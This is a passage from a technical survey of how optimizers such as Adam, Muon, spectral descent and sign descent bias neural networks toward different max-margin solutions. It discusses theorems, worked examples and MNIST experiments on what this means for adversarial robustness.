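The spectral norm leads elsewhere. Give each class 64 neurons, with weights of 1/8 or −1/8 on the 50 coordinates of that class and zero on the others. Choose the signs from a Hadamard matrix, so that every coordinate has a positive weight in exactly half of these neurons and the sign patterns of different coordinates are orthogonal. Set the output weights to 1/√128 for one class and −1/√128 for the other. Then W has spectral norm 1 and v has length 1, so the slope never exceeds 1. Each training input activates 32 neurons and gets a score of

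32 · (10/8) / √128 = 3.54.

This network's spectral parameter margin is therefore 3.54, compared with 1 for network C. Its ℓ2 input margin is at least 3.54, half the ceiling. Any network with at least 128 neurons and the largest possible spectral margin must also have an ℓ2 input margin of at least 3.54. The ranking reverses in the Euclidean norm, where this network's parameter margin is 0.177, half that of C.

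On these data, maximizing the spectral margin would therefore prevent the fragility that maximizing the Euclidean margin produces. But spectral descent may not maximize the spectral margin, because the theorem guarantees only a KKT point, and network C also satisfies the KKT conditions of the spectral problem.

### Adam and Muon with a falling learning rate

Adam and Muon, which developers use to train large language models, are close to sign descent and spectral descent respectively. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to 1 or −1. Muon keeps a running average of each weight matrix's gradient and sets the average's non-zero singular values to 1.

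Gronich and Vardi proved in 2026 that the averaging does not affect the limit under certain conditions. The network must be homogeneous and continuously differentiable in its parameters, which allows the squared ReLU but not the ReLU. The learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/L−1), where L is the order of the network, but its sum over time must be infinite. A rate of 1/t qualifies if L is above 1. They also assume that the direction of the parameters converges and that the limit has a positive margin. Adam then approaches a KKT point of the max-margin problem in the ℓ∞ norm, and Muon approaches a KKT point of the same problem with the norm replaced by the largest spectral norm of the layers. Because the learning rate falls, the gradient changes so little within the averaging window that the average of each sizeable gradient component approaches its current value.

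The experiments trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images, with ten random seeds. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean parameter margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. The ordering was the same for ReLU networks, although the proof would need a further assumption for them, which the runs appeared to violate. The experiments did not measure input robustness, and the paper lists the implications for adversarial robustness among its open questions.

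The theorem also leaves out Adam's stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero. As the gradients vanish, this constant eventually dominates the denominator and Adam behaves like gradient descent, but this may happen too late to matter. In the MNIST experiments in *Flavors of Margin*, Adam with the default constant of 10⁻⁸ first raised the margin that sign descent maximizes, and switched to raising the Euclidean margin only when the loss was below about 10⁻⁷.

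### Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule

Many training runs use a constant or slowly falling learning rate, which the theorem excludes. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, considered learning rates proportional to t^α and found three regimes for Adam without the stability constant:

| Exponent α | For a three-layer network | What Adam maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | Below −0.67 | ℓ∞ parameter margin, for smooth networks |
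| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | −0.67 to −0.17 | ℓ∞ parameter margin, if the gradient's direction converges and no component vanishes |
| Above 1/L − 1/2 | Above −0.17, including a constant rate | A weighted ℓ2 margin whose weights depend on the training run |

The change comes from Adam's running average of past squared gradients, in which old gradients decay at a fixed exponential rate. With a fast schedule, new gradients shrink so quickly that they hardly contribute to this average. The denominators in Adam's updates then decay together, and their ratios stay where earlier training set them. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with a separate constant step size for each parameter, and it minimizes a weighted sum of squared parameters. Parameters with larger early gradients get larger weights in this sum.

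For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no single norm describes the outcome in the fast regime. Their construction uses networks with one neuron per layer and two training examples, both labelled +1. It also implies, though they do not say so, that the initialization alone can change the ℓ2 input margin by a factor of seven. If the examples are (10, 1) and (M, 0), with M large enough, then for any s between 0.01 and 0.99 some choice of initial weights makes the final classifier's coefficients point along (s, 1). The input margin is then (10s + 1)/√(s² + 1), which ranges from 1.1 to 7.7, while the best linear classifier through the origin achieves 10.05.

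In experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images, the slowest schedule gave the largest ℓ∞ parameter margin and the fast schedules gave the smallest. With a stability constant of 10⁻⁸ and ordinary initial weights, this ordering persisted to the end of training. The paper reports parameter margins and losses but no adversarial attacks.

### When Muon loses its spectral bias

Computing singular values is slow, so practical implementations of Muon approximate the step. They divide the gradient matrix G by ‖G‖ + ε, where ‖G‖ is its Euclidean (Frobenius) norm and ε is typically 10⁻⁷. They then run five iterations of Newton–Schulz, each of which applies a polynomial that pushes the singular values towards 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that for linear classifiers on separable data, this version of Muon finds the Euclidean max-margin solution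 if the step size is small enough.

Late in training, ‖G‖ is much smaller than ε, so the polynomial's input is roughly G/ε, whose singular values are all tiny. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, so the step becomes nearly a multiple of G, as in gradient descent. The differences between the two training paths add up to a finite amount, which does not affect the limiting direction.

Suppose the only training example is the 2-by-2 matrix diag(2, 1). The Euclidean solution is then proportional to diag(2, 1) and has an ℓ2 input margin of 2.24, while the spectral solution is proportional to diag(1, 1) and has an ℓ2 input margin of 2.12. If perturbations are measured in the nuclear norm instead, the margin is 2.5 for the Euclidean solution and 3 for the spectral one. In this example, losing the spectral bias slightly improves robustness in ℓ2 but reduces it in the nuclear norm.

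Removing ε does not restore the spectral bias. Wu and colleagues show that Muon with ε = 0 and a fixed number of iterations can converge to a direction that maximizes neither margin. In the 2-by-2 example, the usual polynomial makes the first diagonal entry smaller than the second. They recover the spectral solution by increasing the number of iterations logarithmically with time. For a simpler cubic polynomial, ε can stay fixed, but the schedule in their proof requires 69 iterations per step after a million steps. For the usual polynomial, their proof also requires a randomized ε that depends on the gradient.

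The Euclidean bias may set in too late to affect ordinary training. Five applications of Muon's usual polynomial multiply a tiny singular value by about 485, so with ε = 10⁻⁷ the step becomes linear in the gradient only when the gradient norm is around 10⁻¹⁰ or less. The analysis covers only linear classifiers, and the experiments track the weights and their margins but don't test adversarial attacks. It is not known whether practical Muon loses its spectral bias in ReLU networks.

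### Adversarial training with different optimizers

In *The Price of Implicit Bias*, Tsilivis and colleagues asked whether the optimizer's geometry affects robustness on new data after adversarial training. They proved the analogue of the 2018 theorem for linear classifiers. If some linear classifier can withstand ℓp attacks of size ε on the whole training set, steepest descent in the ℓr norm maximizes the smallest score under attack relative to ‖w‖ᵣ. The choice of optimizer matters less as ε approaches the largest value for which such a classifier exists, and at that value steepest descent selects the same classifier in every norm.

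The effect on new data depends on how much the attack enlarges the class of possible solutions. Frank, Srebro and colleagues, in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Robust ML*, a set of slides on the same work, give a 2020 bound on the complexity of linear classifiers with ‖w‖ᵣ ≤ 1, meaning how well they can fit random labels. With m training examples, the attack adds at most

ε · max(d^(1 − 1/p − 1/r), 1) / (2√m),

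and a lower bound of the same form shows that the dependence on d is real. For ℓ∞ attacks the power of d is √d if r = 2 and 1 if r = 1.

Multiplying this by the true classifier's norm gives the attack terms in the earlier bounds for sparse and dense classifiers. The bounds therefore predict that coordinate descent has a large advantage when the data is labeled by a linear "teacher" with few non-zero weights, and no advantage when all the teacher's weights are non-zero.

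The experiments used Gaussian inputs in 512 dimensions and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. They compared coordinate descent, gradient descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal linear network, which favours a small ℓ1 norm. They measured the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data. When the training was adversarial, both accuracies were measured under attack.

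With a sparse teacher, which had about four non-zero weights, coordinate descent and the diagonal network had smaller gaps than gradient descent even without attacks, and their advantage grew when ε was a quarter of its largest possible value. With a dense teacher, the three methods generalized about equally well without attacks, but under adversarial training their gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points when training data were scarce, which the bounds had not predicted. When the teacher was dense and the inputs had only a few non-zero coordinates, coordinate descent was no better than gradient descent, as the bounds had suggested.

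For neural networks, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which they found easier to run than other forms of steepest descent. They trained two-layer ReLU networks without biases on 250 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 2 and 7. Without attacks, the optimizer made little difference. With ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2, both methods reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but sign descent was on average 4.11 percentage points more accurate on attacked test images over three seeds. Late in training, test accuracy under attack fell with gradient descent but not with sign descent.

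This result is direct evidence that the optimizer can change robustness on new inputs, though it comes from one small task and three seeds. It doesn't show that sign descent gave a larger input margin on the training set, because both networks withstood the attacks there. The result contradicts a simple extension of the linear theory, in which sign descent matches ℓ1 attacks and is the wrong choice for ℓ∞ attacks. The bound for two-layer networks cannot explain it, since the bound's factor for ℓ∞ perturbations is 1/(kd).

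The order reversed for convolutional networks on all ten digits, where gradient descent was more accurate than sign descent under attack. Its lead grew with larger perturbations and fewer training images. These networks had biases and were not homogeneous, so the margin theorems do not establish what either optimizer maximizes in them.
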